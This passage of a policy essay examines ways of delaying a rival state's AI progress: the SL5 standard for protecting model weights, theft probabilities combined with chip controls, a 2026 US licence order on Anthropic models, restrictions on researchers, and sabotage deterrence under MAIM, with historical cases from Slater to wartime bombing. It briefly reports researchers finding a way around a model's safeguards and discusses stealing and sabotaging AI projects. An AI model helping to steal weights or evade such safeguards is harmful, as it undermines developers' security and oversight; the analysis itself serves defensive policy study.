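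The most detailed account of level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. In March 2026 it published a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main requirements are:

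- The network used to develop and train protected models has no connection to the outside world.
- Within that network, the weights stay in enclaves that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single site.
- A physical limit on outgoing data stops the weights from leaving an enclave even if other defences fail.
- The buildings have shielding against stray radio signals, guarded entrances and no wireless devices.
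- Two people must approve any critical operation on a protected model, and staff with the most access undergo the deepest vetting.
- AI chips keep their memory closed to the computers that host them, and encrypt what they send to each other.

The limit on outgoing data shows how a security measure turns into months of delay. A two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte a second. At a tenth of that speed it would take

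2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 230 days. With Chinese models three to eight months behind, a rival might well have an equal model of its own by then, so a still tighter limit would add little delay. The same limit gives almost no protection to a secret that fits in a few lines of code.

Most of these measures take years to put in place. A company cannot easily add shielding to a finished data centre, and chip designers need years to build in new security features, so AI companies must ask for them early in a chip's design. Vetting enough staff also takes time, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can do it well enough without government help. They also doubt that anyone can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. They do not know whether developers could still spread a training run across distant sites, since large transfers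 between enclaves might have to travel on encrypted disks. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so.

Companies are well short of that. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and by mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at level 3. It says Anthropic has adopted some level 4 measures, including allowing only approved programs to run. But it also lists recent lapses at Anthropic, such as an unauthorised group gaining access to its Mythos Preview model through a contractor in April. The reported lapses involved access, information and source code, rather than weights.

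AI companies have done little planning for how to stop a state from stealing their weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and doubted that Anthropic would be ready in time. Google DeepMind planned only up to security level 4.

Security can also slow the company that adopts it. Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that they cannot replace their many foreign engineers with citizens. If security delays a rival by four months but slows the leader by five, the lead shrinks. Some improvements cause much less delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in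 which he says that Anthropic's six-week training delay was primarily to improve alignment and the security of the next model's weights. Lifland estimates that this sets dangerous capabilities back by two to three days, which suggests the delay is worthwhile if it prevents even one theft.

### How quickly do rivals rediscover a method?

The time a rival needs to develop an equal model independently, *R*, is hard to measure because developers watch each other closely. One of the two cases Epoch AI offers is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information about how it worked.

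The other case began in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several laboratories released similar models within months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the preview, and Epoch estimates that training R1 took roughly a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Both cases suggest that a good idea stays exclusive for months rather than years. But people remember them because they succeeded, and attempts that failed or took three years attract less attention. The academics also only came close to matching AlphaFold 2, which needed far less compute than today's leading language models. Their work is better evidence about how fast ideas spread than about how fast a company short of chips could use them.

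Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. Epoch suggests that a training run takes three months, so *R* is at least roughly that long for a rival that starts training only after the release. Chinese developers also spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out themselves. Epoch doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, especially since the leaders can copy ideas too.

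In both cases the leader had announced its success. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into it, an effect Epoch compares to the four-minute mile. A company that kept a breakthrough completely secret would deny its rivals this encouragement, and they might take much longer to find the method. But the secret would be hard to keep, because researchers gossip and change jobs.

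### What stolen weights are worth without chips

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only the compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. A few servers may provide enough compute for a hacking campaign, but using the model throughout an economy or to automate research takes a great many chips.

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If so, a Chinese developer that stole an American model could run about one AI researcher of the same quality for every nine in America. The gap in progress would probably be smaller than nine to one, because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But the Chinese developer would also have less compute for experiments and for training a successor, so its model would gradually fall behind unless it kept stealing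 new ones.

Renting chips abroad could get around the shortage, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), would hinder a thief too. It restricts supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies for almost any purpose. The only use it exempts is running recommender systems for online shops and social media.

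Chip controls and weight security therefore make each other more valuable. Suppose that a rival has the same chance *p* of stealing the weights each month, and would otherwise have an equal model after *m* months. Its average wait is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*) ÷ −ln(1 − *p*) months.

The table compares a resilient rival, which needs five months to catch up without theft, with a fragile one, which needs 24.

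| Monthly chance of theft | Average wait if *m* is 5 | Average wait if *m* is 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 3.9 months | 8.7 months |
| 5% | 4.4 months | 13.8 months |
| None | 5.0 months | 24.0 months |

If a resilient rival has a 20% chance of stealing the weights, cutting that chance to 5% adds about a month and a half to its wait. Chip controls strong enough to raise *m* to 24 would add about as much, because the rival would probably steal the weights long before then. Doing both adds almost eleven months. A government that tightens chip controls while AI companies remain easy to steal from may therefore gain very little delay.

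### The American licence order of June 2026

Governments can also restrict who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

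The government was concerned about hacking. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after eighteen days, and wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). During the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

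The order is no longer in force, but the government could try something similar. Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis novel, because the department had for years advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case did not settle whether the department had the power it used.

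Such an order can delay China's efforts to imitate models, but not to steal their weights, because spies would ignore a licensing requirement. Nobody could distil the two models while they were switched off, which might have increased *I* by up to eighteen days, but distillers kept any outputs they had already collected.

Most of the harm fell on others, including businesses and governments in allied countries, which lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best of those models are Chinese, so a measure that pushed allies towards them would give Chinese developers more customers, and so more money for research.

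### Is security worth having against a rival that can keep up?

Weight security has benefits that don't depend on China being fragile. One is that it keeps models away from criminals, though only until someone publishes an equally capable model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so secrecy would protect defenders for about that long.

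Thiergart argues that security would still matter even if China had caught up, mainly because of sabotage. If two countries are level when AI begins to automate AI research, each has a strong reason to damage the other's project, and the victim might never regain its position. The barriers that protect the weights from theft also help to keep saboteurs out. Other states with capable hackers would also have reasons to attack, regardless of China's capabilities.

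A few months of secrecy could also matter much more at that moment than they do now. Suppose a new model makes research four times as fast, and a resilient rival needs five months to build an equally good one. In those five months, the leader could do research that would have taken 20 months at the old pace, while the rival could do only five months' worth. If the rival stole the model on the first day, its research would speed up too, as far as its supply of chips allowed. The leader could put its extra research into alignment, though it might gain less there if AI is better at improving models than at making them safe.

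To get this benefit, companies need strong security before automated researchers arrive. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have them by 2028. If OpenAI is right and the task force meets its target, level 5 security could be ready just in time or about a year late.

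## Can a rival be starved of skilled researchers?

A rival with chips, or a stolen copy of a model, still needs people who can build the next model. Several governments therefore try to control where such people study and work. When these policies target China, they assume that its AI progress depends on people who trained or worked abroad, and would slow without them. The policies fail if Chinese universities and companies can train enough replacements, or if they do not change where the important researchers end up working.

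### How governments restrict skilled people

| Instrument | Intended effect | When it affects the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Visa limits | The rival's students and scientists cannot learn abroad | After about five years, for new doctoral students |
| Rules on sharing technology | Foreign nationals can work in the country, but not on the most sensitive projects | Within months |
| Employment bans | A country's own citizens may not work for the rival | At once |
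| Poaching | The rival's best people leave for higher pay or better equipment | At once |
| Exit limits | Experts cannot take their skills abroad | At once, for people about to leave |

If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the same office, American law counts this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign staff of every nationality, which the law firm Mayer Brown considers unprecedented.

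In the best-known employment ban, the United States in October 2022 forbade its citizens and permanent residents to help Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. The ban worked quickly because it applied to people who already had the skills. Visa limits on students work much more slowly. A student prevented from starting a doctorate in autumn 2026 would have finished in about 2031, so the limits would take effect too late to help Amodei's plan. They might help a slower scheme such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but by then AI may be doing so much of the research that the supply of people matters less than the supply of chips.

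### Tacit knowledge

Restricting a rival's access to skilled researchers makes sense only if they have knowledge that documents don't contain. This is called tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by working with someone who has it and that nobody can fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, thought that people always know more than they can say.

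In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published in journals, but only teams that had been in contact with people who had already built one succeeded, and some failed even with that help.

AI researchers publish a lot, but a paper usually describes the version of a method that worked and leaves out most of the versions that failed. An engineer who has seen several large training runs go wrong may be able to tell whether a sudden jump in the error comes from bad data, a poor setting or a faulty chip. This experience is especially useful to a company short of compute, because a new colleague who can rule out half of the planned experiments halves the compute needed for that work.

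Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left an American company in early 2024, for example, had probably never trained a model to reason at length. The ability to pick good research problems lasts longer. A rival therefore needs a steady flow of people from the leading companies if it needs recent techniques, but a few who came home years ago may be enough if it needs good judgement.

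### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 223 people credited, 201 had affiliations listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

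The Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, added two more papers to it in June 2026. The study then covered 356 authors, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But this was true of only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. If the catalogue has affiliations for all 31, that is 32% of the core group, compared with 56% of the other authors with known affiliations. DeepSeek could evidently recruit most of its staff from people who had never left China, but its core group seems to rely more on experience abroad.

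These figures are not fully reliable, because OpenAlex seems to have confused some of the many Chinese researchers who share a name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current affiliations of DeepSeek authors. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although his known career, from Zhejiang University to a hedge fund and then DeepSeek, has all been in China.

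If the catalogue merges several people into one record, that record will show more countries and more citations than any of them has. This could explain part of another finding in the update, that the 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations. The catalogue also misses some affiliations because they are taken from publications. It would miss, for example, somebody who took a master's degree in Boston and published nothing there.

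DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, but 47 of them worked in data annotation, business or compliance rather than research. These people have less reason to train abroad, so including them probably raises the share of authors who never left China.

### Do Chinese researchers leave the United States?

Zegart and Johnston's sample cannot support their conclusion that American universities train Chinese researchers but fail to keep them. The sample consists of people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou. Most of them live in China, so those with American experience are mostly people who came back. The many who stayed in the United States are not in the sample.

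A fairer test starts with researchers in America and follows them over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, follows researchers identified in an older study. That study drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and recorded the careers of their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

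With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. The study also classifies institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing laboratory would count as having stayed. Still, the result fits older evidence. According to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America through 2018 stayed for at least five years. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

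The United States is attracting fewer new researchers. In the 2019 sample, 59% of authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated the study for 2022, the figures were 42% and 28%. Nearly half of the 2022 authors had first degrees from China, and more of them than before were choosing to stay there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

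America has come to depend on Chinese researchers. People with undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities made up 27% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% in 2022. If China stopped sending researchers to America and recalled those already there, American laboratories might suffer more than Chinese ones would from losing access to American universities.

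### Restrictions in 2026

American rules have become stricter for foreign students of every nationality. Since 15 September 2026, the government has admitted them for at most four years, and anyone who needs longer must apply to stay or get a new visa (AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026)). More than 95% of foreign doctoral students in physics and astronomy need more than four years to finish their degrees. The National Science Foundation also plans to bar the use of its grants for research with Chinese organisations that other agencies consider a security risk.

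Foreign workers also face higher barriers. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* described a plan to charge $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. China had just launched its own visa programme, which could attract such workers. In January 2026, eleven senators called for a ban on Chinese citizens in the national laboratories, according to LatestLY's *US Senators Urge Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*. The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, had objected to an earlier proposal to limit access. AIP reports that citizens of China and Russia made up about a fifth of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign users in fiscal year 2023.

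China restricts foreign travel by its own AI experts. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers must hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* found that some people at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Beijing had told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, and stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country.

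Under regulations that took effect on 15 September, China can also stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval for even a short trip. 黃 (2026) points out in *怕都跑去美國？* that this is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows how many families it covers. The regulations are public, but the reports about passports and families rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

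### Samuel Slater and the British artisan bans

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep its industrial skills at home. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and let the government strip artisans of their rights as British subjects if they refused to return. From 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery, and later banned the export of drawings and models.

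Samuel Slater apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He memorized the designs and sailed for New York in 1789, reportedly dressed as a farm worker. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines based on Arkwright's, but his workers could not make them run well. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they had a working mill.

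Brown had the machines and the money but lacked someone who knew how the machines should run, so the case is good evidence for tacit knowledge. It does little to show that one man made American industry possible. Other British immigrants had been building spinning machines in Massachusetts before Slater arrived, and American states and merchants offered rewards to anyone who could build them. If Slater had stayed in Derbyshire, somebody else would probably have done what he did within a few years.

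The bans may have gained Britain more time than the story of Slater's disguise suggests. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, nineteen years before Slater's in Rhode Island. But a war, a shortage of capital and cheap British cloth also held American spinning back in those years, so the laws can account for only part of the delay. Officials could search trunks for drawings but could not tell what a passenger knew, and Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 largely because it was hard to enforce.

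### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, at 23. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War, and applied for citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to go home, officials arrested him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his secret knowledge would go out of date. He left in September 1955, after talks between the two governments about citizens each was holding. Within about a year he was running China's new missile research academy.

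The detention made some sense as a way of protecting secrets, since Qian had no access to classified work after 1950 and rocketry changed a great deal over the next five years. But China gained a scientist who could train engineers, organise a large programme and persuade its leaders to pay for one, and these abilities did not go out of date. The delay probably did China little harm, because in 1950 the country had hardly any industry to build missiles with.

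China would have had missiles without Qian Xuesen, though probably later. Its first, flown in November 1960, was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet engineers had helped until Moscow withdrew them that summer. Several of Qian's senior colleagues had also trained abroad, including Ren Xinmin at the University of Michigan and Huang Weilu in London. Qian's absence might have delayed the programme by a few years, especially after the Soviet engineers left. Losing all the foreign-trained engineers would have hurt it far more, but no American policy could have caused that, because some were already in China by 1950.

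The most important American decision was to withdraw Qian's clearance. He had been in the country for fifteen years and wanted to become a citizen. If the government had let him keep working, he would probably have spent the rest of his career building American rockets.

### Do restrictions send talent to the rival?

Qian's case supports the main objection to restrictions, which is that they drive skilled people into the rival's laboratories. The Hoover Institution warns that refusing visas to Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a few people with experience at the leading companies may be worth more to China than many without it.

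A simple calculation shows how much more. Suppose that 100 talented Chinese students apply to American universities, and that a fraction *q* of those admitted will eventually go home. If the United States admits them all, China gets 100 × *q* researchers with American experience. If it refuses them all and they stay in China, China gets 100 without it. Let *v* be the number of home-trained researchers that one returnee is worth. Refusing the students then hurts China only if

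*v* > 1 ÷ *q*.

In the Carnegie sample, about 10% of students returned home, so a returnee would have to be worth more than ten home-trained researchers for refusing students to weaken the rival. Over the plausible range of return rates, 5% to 18%, that threshold falls from 20 to about six. It would be two if half of the students returned. Some of those refused would go to Britain or Canada instead, which makes refusal look somewhat better. But the calculation ignores the nearly 90 researchers the United States would lose for every 100 students it refused.

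A few returnees may well pass the test. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in the Carnegie sample, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Yang may be worth far more to China than ten ordinary researchers. But Liang founded DeepSeek in the same year without any known experience abroad, so China could produce at least one leading laboratory without a returnee in charge.

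Even if returnees like Yang matter enormously, refusing visas to students is a bad way to stop them, because a visa officer cannot tell which of a hundred 22-year-olds will found an important company. Such people are easier to identify ten years later, when the United States could offer them permanent residence and interesting work.

China's exit limits make it harder to poach researchers still in the country, but they may also discourage those abroad from coming home. A scientist in California considering a job at Alibaba now has to consider whether she and her family will be able to travel afterwards. Younger researchers in China have a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a similar warning from Bloomberg. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singapore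 newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Data on H-1B visa applicants could settle much of this. For years the United States chose among them by lottery, so winners and losers were alike on average. Comparing where Chinese AI researchers in both groups worked five years later would show how many of those refused went to Chinese companies, went to Canada, or found another way to stay in the United States.

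Estimating *v* is harder. Analysts could check by hand the careers of the main contributors at Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and see whether a team gets more out of its compute after hiring someone from a leading American company. Teams that are already improving may find it easier to recruit such people, so analysts would need to check whether the improvement began before the hire. If the gains appear only after recent hires and fade within a year or two, China needs a continuing flow of people from American companies, and stopping that flow would slow it down. If teams whose members all trained in China improve just as fast, restrictions on researchers will do little except deprive American laboratories of staff.

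## If a rival's AI project were sabotaged, how quickly could it rebuild?

Sabotage destroys work a rival has already done, whereas export controls, security measures and visa rules try to slow its future work. Sabotage delays the rival only for as long as the repairs take. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from trying to dominate through AI.

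In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang list the possible attacks in order of escalation: spying, secret interference, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they think it should postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections, which could later replace the threats of attack.

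The threat can deter a rival only if four things are true:

1. The attacker can see the dangerous project in time.
2. It can hit the project.
3. The damage lasts long enough to matter.
4. The rival believes that the attacker would go through with it.

The third premise is the fragility assumption in its *rebuild* form, and most of the historical evidence bears on it.

### Seeing the project, hitting it and being believed

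Satellites can find large data centres but cannot detect improvements in algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, although they had good reason to be watching. A government could also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Hendrycks would set the threshold for an attack at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He thinks they would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible during that time. If it took only days or weeks, as some critics expect, the attacker might have only one chance to act.

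The second premise is probably the safest. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Saboteurs would also have years to interfere with the construction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that developers might learn to spread training over many sites, which would leave an attacker with no single target worth hitting.

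They also doubt that anyone would believe the threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government that sabotaged an American AI project could be risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a threat can work without being precise. No state has taken down the American power grid, for instance, even though nobody knows exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. But if a vague American threat is enough to protect the power grid, it may also be enough to protect American data centres, and then China could not deter an American project.

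### Is delay enough to deter?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that states could slow each other's AI projects but doubts that they could stop them. MIRI has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, so it does not object to the aim of stopping such projects. But it argues that a government which expects either to rule the world or to be ruled by someone else will tolerate a delay. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese players usually sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. These games are weak evidence because the players have to guess what the attacks would do, and MIRI calls the sample limited.

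Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that a state is about as badly off if it stops its project as if the project is sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. The state might therefore just as well continue and hope the project survives.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a state gains *G* if its project survives, which has probability *p*, and that an attack costs it *H* on top of the lost project. Suppose also that stopping brings a benefit *B*, for example because the rival stops too. Carrying on is worthwhile if

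*p* > (*B* + *H*) ÷ (*G* + *H*).

If *B* and *H* are both zero, the case Rehman and colleagues have in mind, any chance of success is worth taking. If each is a quarter of *G*, the state needs a more than 40% chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races despite the threat must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Racing also confirms its rivals' fears and gives them grounds for harsher measures. A state that stopped could gain some assurance that others had stopped too. They add that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since repeated or threatened disruption would slow the project and might steer it towards less dangerous methods.

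This reply is fairly convincing about *B*. Raising *H* is riskier because it means threatening things other than the project, and MIRI says threats of general punishment are more likely to escalate than threats to make one project fail. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or assembling enough of them for a leading model. Those activities are easier to watch, though banning them would also deprive the world of some of AI's benefits.

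RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that attacking it would be pointless. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences and so stay vulnerable. But each superpower left its cities exposed while going to great lengths to make sure its missiles would survive. Which precedent fits depends on whether an AI project is more like a city or a missile, and it has some features of both.

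### What survives an attack

Most of what a developer has learned would survive the loss of a data centre. Its engineers would still know which experiments had failed, and their code is small enough to store elsewhere. Chinese developers use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so repeating a lost run would take less than half of the project's total compute. Epoch AI puts the length of a training run at three months, so a developer with enough chips could recover from even a total loss in about that time.

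A sabotaged project would rarely lose everything, because developers save copies of a model while they train it. MIRI expects them to resume from the last good copy. If that copy is a week old, they lose a week of training. Secret tampering could do more harm than open destruction, since a developer that discovered it late would not know which copies to trust.

Each extra copy of the weights makes the project harder to destroy but also gives thieves another chance to steal the model. A developer that keeps its best model at one heavily guarded site is prioritizing preventing theft over surviving sabotage.

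Chips are different because nobody can copy them. A developer that loses some can take others from its less urgent work, buy replacements or wait for domestic factories to make them. Suppose an attack destroyed a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. At 2026 rates, Nvidia produces that much computing power in less than two days. All of China's AI chipmakers together, some still using foreign memory, would need about five weeks. If the project could get only a fifth of their output, it would wait five and a half months. For a loss ten times as large, Nvidia would need 16 days and the whole Chinese industry 11 months.

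An American developer would therefore be waiting for buildings and electricity long after the new chips had arrived, while a Chinese developer cut off from imports might be waiting for the chips. The delay that sabotage causes in China thus depends partly on export controls. Without them, China could import replacement chips, and the delay would last only as long as the repairs.

The same reasoning poses a problem for a policy that is meant to be mutual. The better the chip controls work, the longer an American attack would delay China, and the less China's ability to retaliate in kind would worry Washington. China could reduce this imbalance by cutting off Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But that would be far graver than sabotaging a single project, and China might not be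 willing to risk it.

The victim's resolve to rebuild may also survive the attack, and could grow. A government that had seen AI as one promising industry among several would now have good evidence that its enemies thought AI decisive, and it could give the rebuilt project priority access to money, electricity and chips.

### How often would the attacker have to return?

If each attack stops a project for *t* weeks and the attacker can strike every *a* weeks, the project runs for a fraction 1 − *t*/*a* of the time. The table assumes that each attack stops work for three weeks, that the developer keeps its saved work, and that the project would otherwise take a year.

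| Time between attacks | Average speed of the project | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 75% | 4 months |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 1 year |
| 4 weeks | 25% | 3 years |
| 3 weeks | 0 | It never finishes |

Even the slowest of these campaigns would delay the leader by four months, and Chinese models now trail American ones by three to eight months. A four-month delay might be enough for a state that only wanted to catch up, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that disruption can be useful without stopping a project. Preventing superintelligence altogether would require keeping up the fastest of these campaigns for as long as the rival kept trying, and each attack would risk a wider war.

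### German ball bearings, aircraft and oil

After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey collected German factory records and questioned the officials who had run the war economy. The survey, whose summary report Air University has republished, is unusually good evidence about sabotage because it shows the victim's own output before and after each attack.

American planners chose ball bearings as a target because almost every machine needs them and about half of Germany's came from around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers badly damaged the plants, and the plants' output in September was 35% of what it had been before. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack the town again for four months.

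Germany used the time to put one official in charge, with first claim on workers and materials, spread production among smaller sites, and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing. It also drew on large stocks, and the bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. Despite further raids, output had returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

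The attacks on aircraft factories had a similar result. Bombers hit every known plant in the last week of February 1944 and the weeks after it, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. It received 39,807 planes in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids on the factories. The air force still collapsed, because American escort fighters were killing its experienced pilots and it was running out of fuel, both of which were harder to replace than planes.

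The campaign against oil began in May 1944. Germany's only source of aviation fuel was a group of 13 main plants and three smaller ones that made fuel from coal. Their total output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. As many as 350,000 people worked to repair the plants, disperse them and move them underground. They were able to work quickly at Leuna, the largest plant.

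| Attacks on Leuna | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Partial production in about 10 days |
| 28 May | Partial production on 3 June, 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | Production after 2 days, 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Production after 3 days, 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
| 2 November, a small raid | 28% by 20 November |
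| Six heavy raids in November and December | 15% in January 1945 |

Repeated bombing held the Leuna plant to an average of 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Any one of the first four attacks, taken alone, would have made the plant look resilient, because none kept it closed for even two weeks. Bombers dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on this one plant, half as much again as on the ball-bearing industry.

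Bombing was only one cause of Germany's fuel shortage. Romania and Hungary had supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, and in August 1944 the Soviet army captured the Romanian oil fields. Germany lost its main outside supplier while its own plants were being bombed. A country could face a similar combination if it lost a data centre while chip controls were in force.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

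On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq could not rebuild the reactor without foreign help and never did, so judged only by its effect on the reactor, the raid was a complete success.

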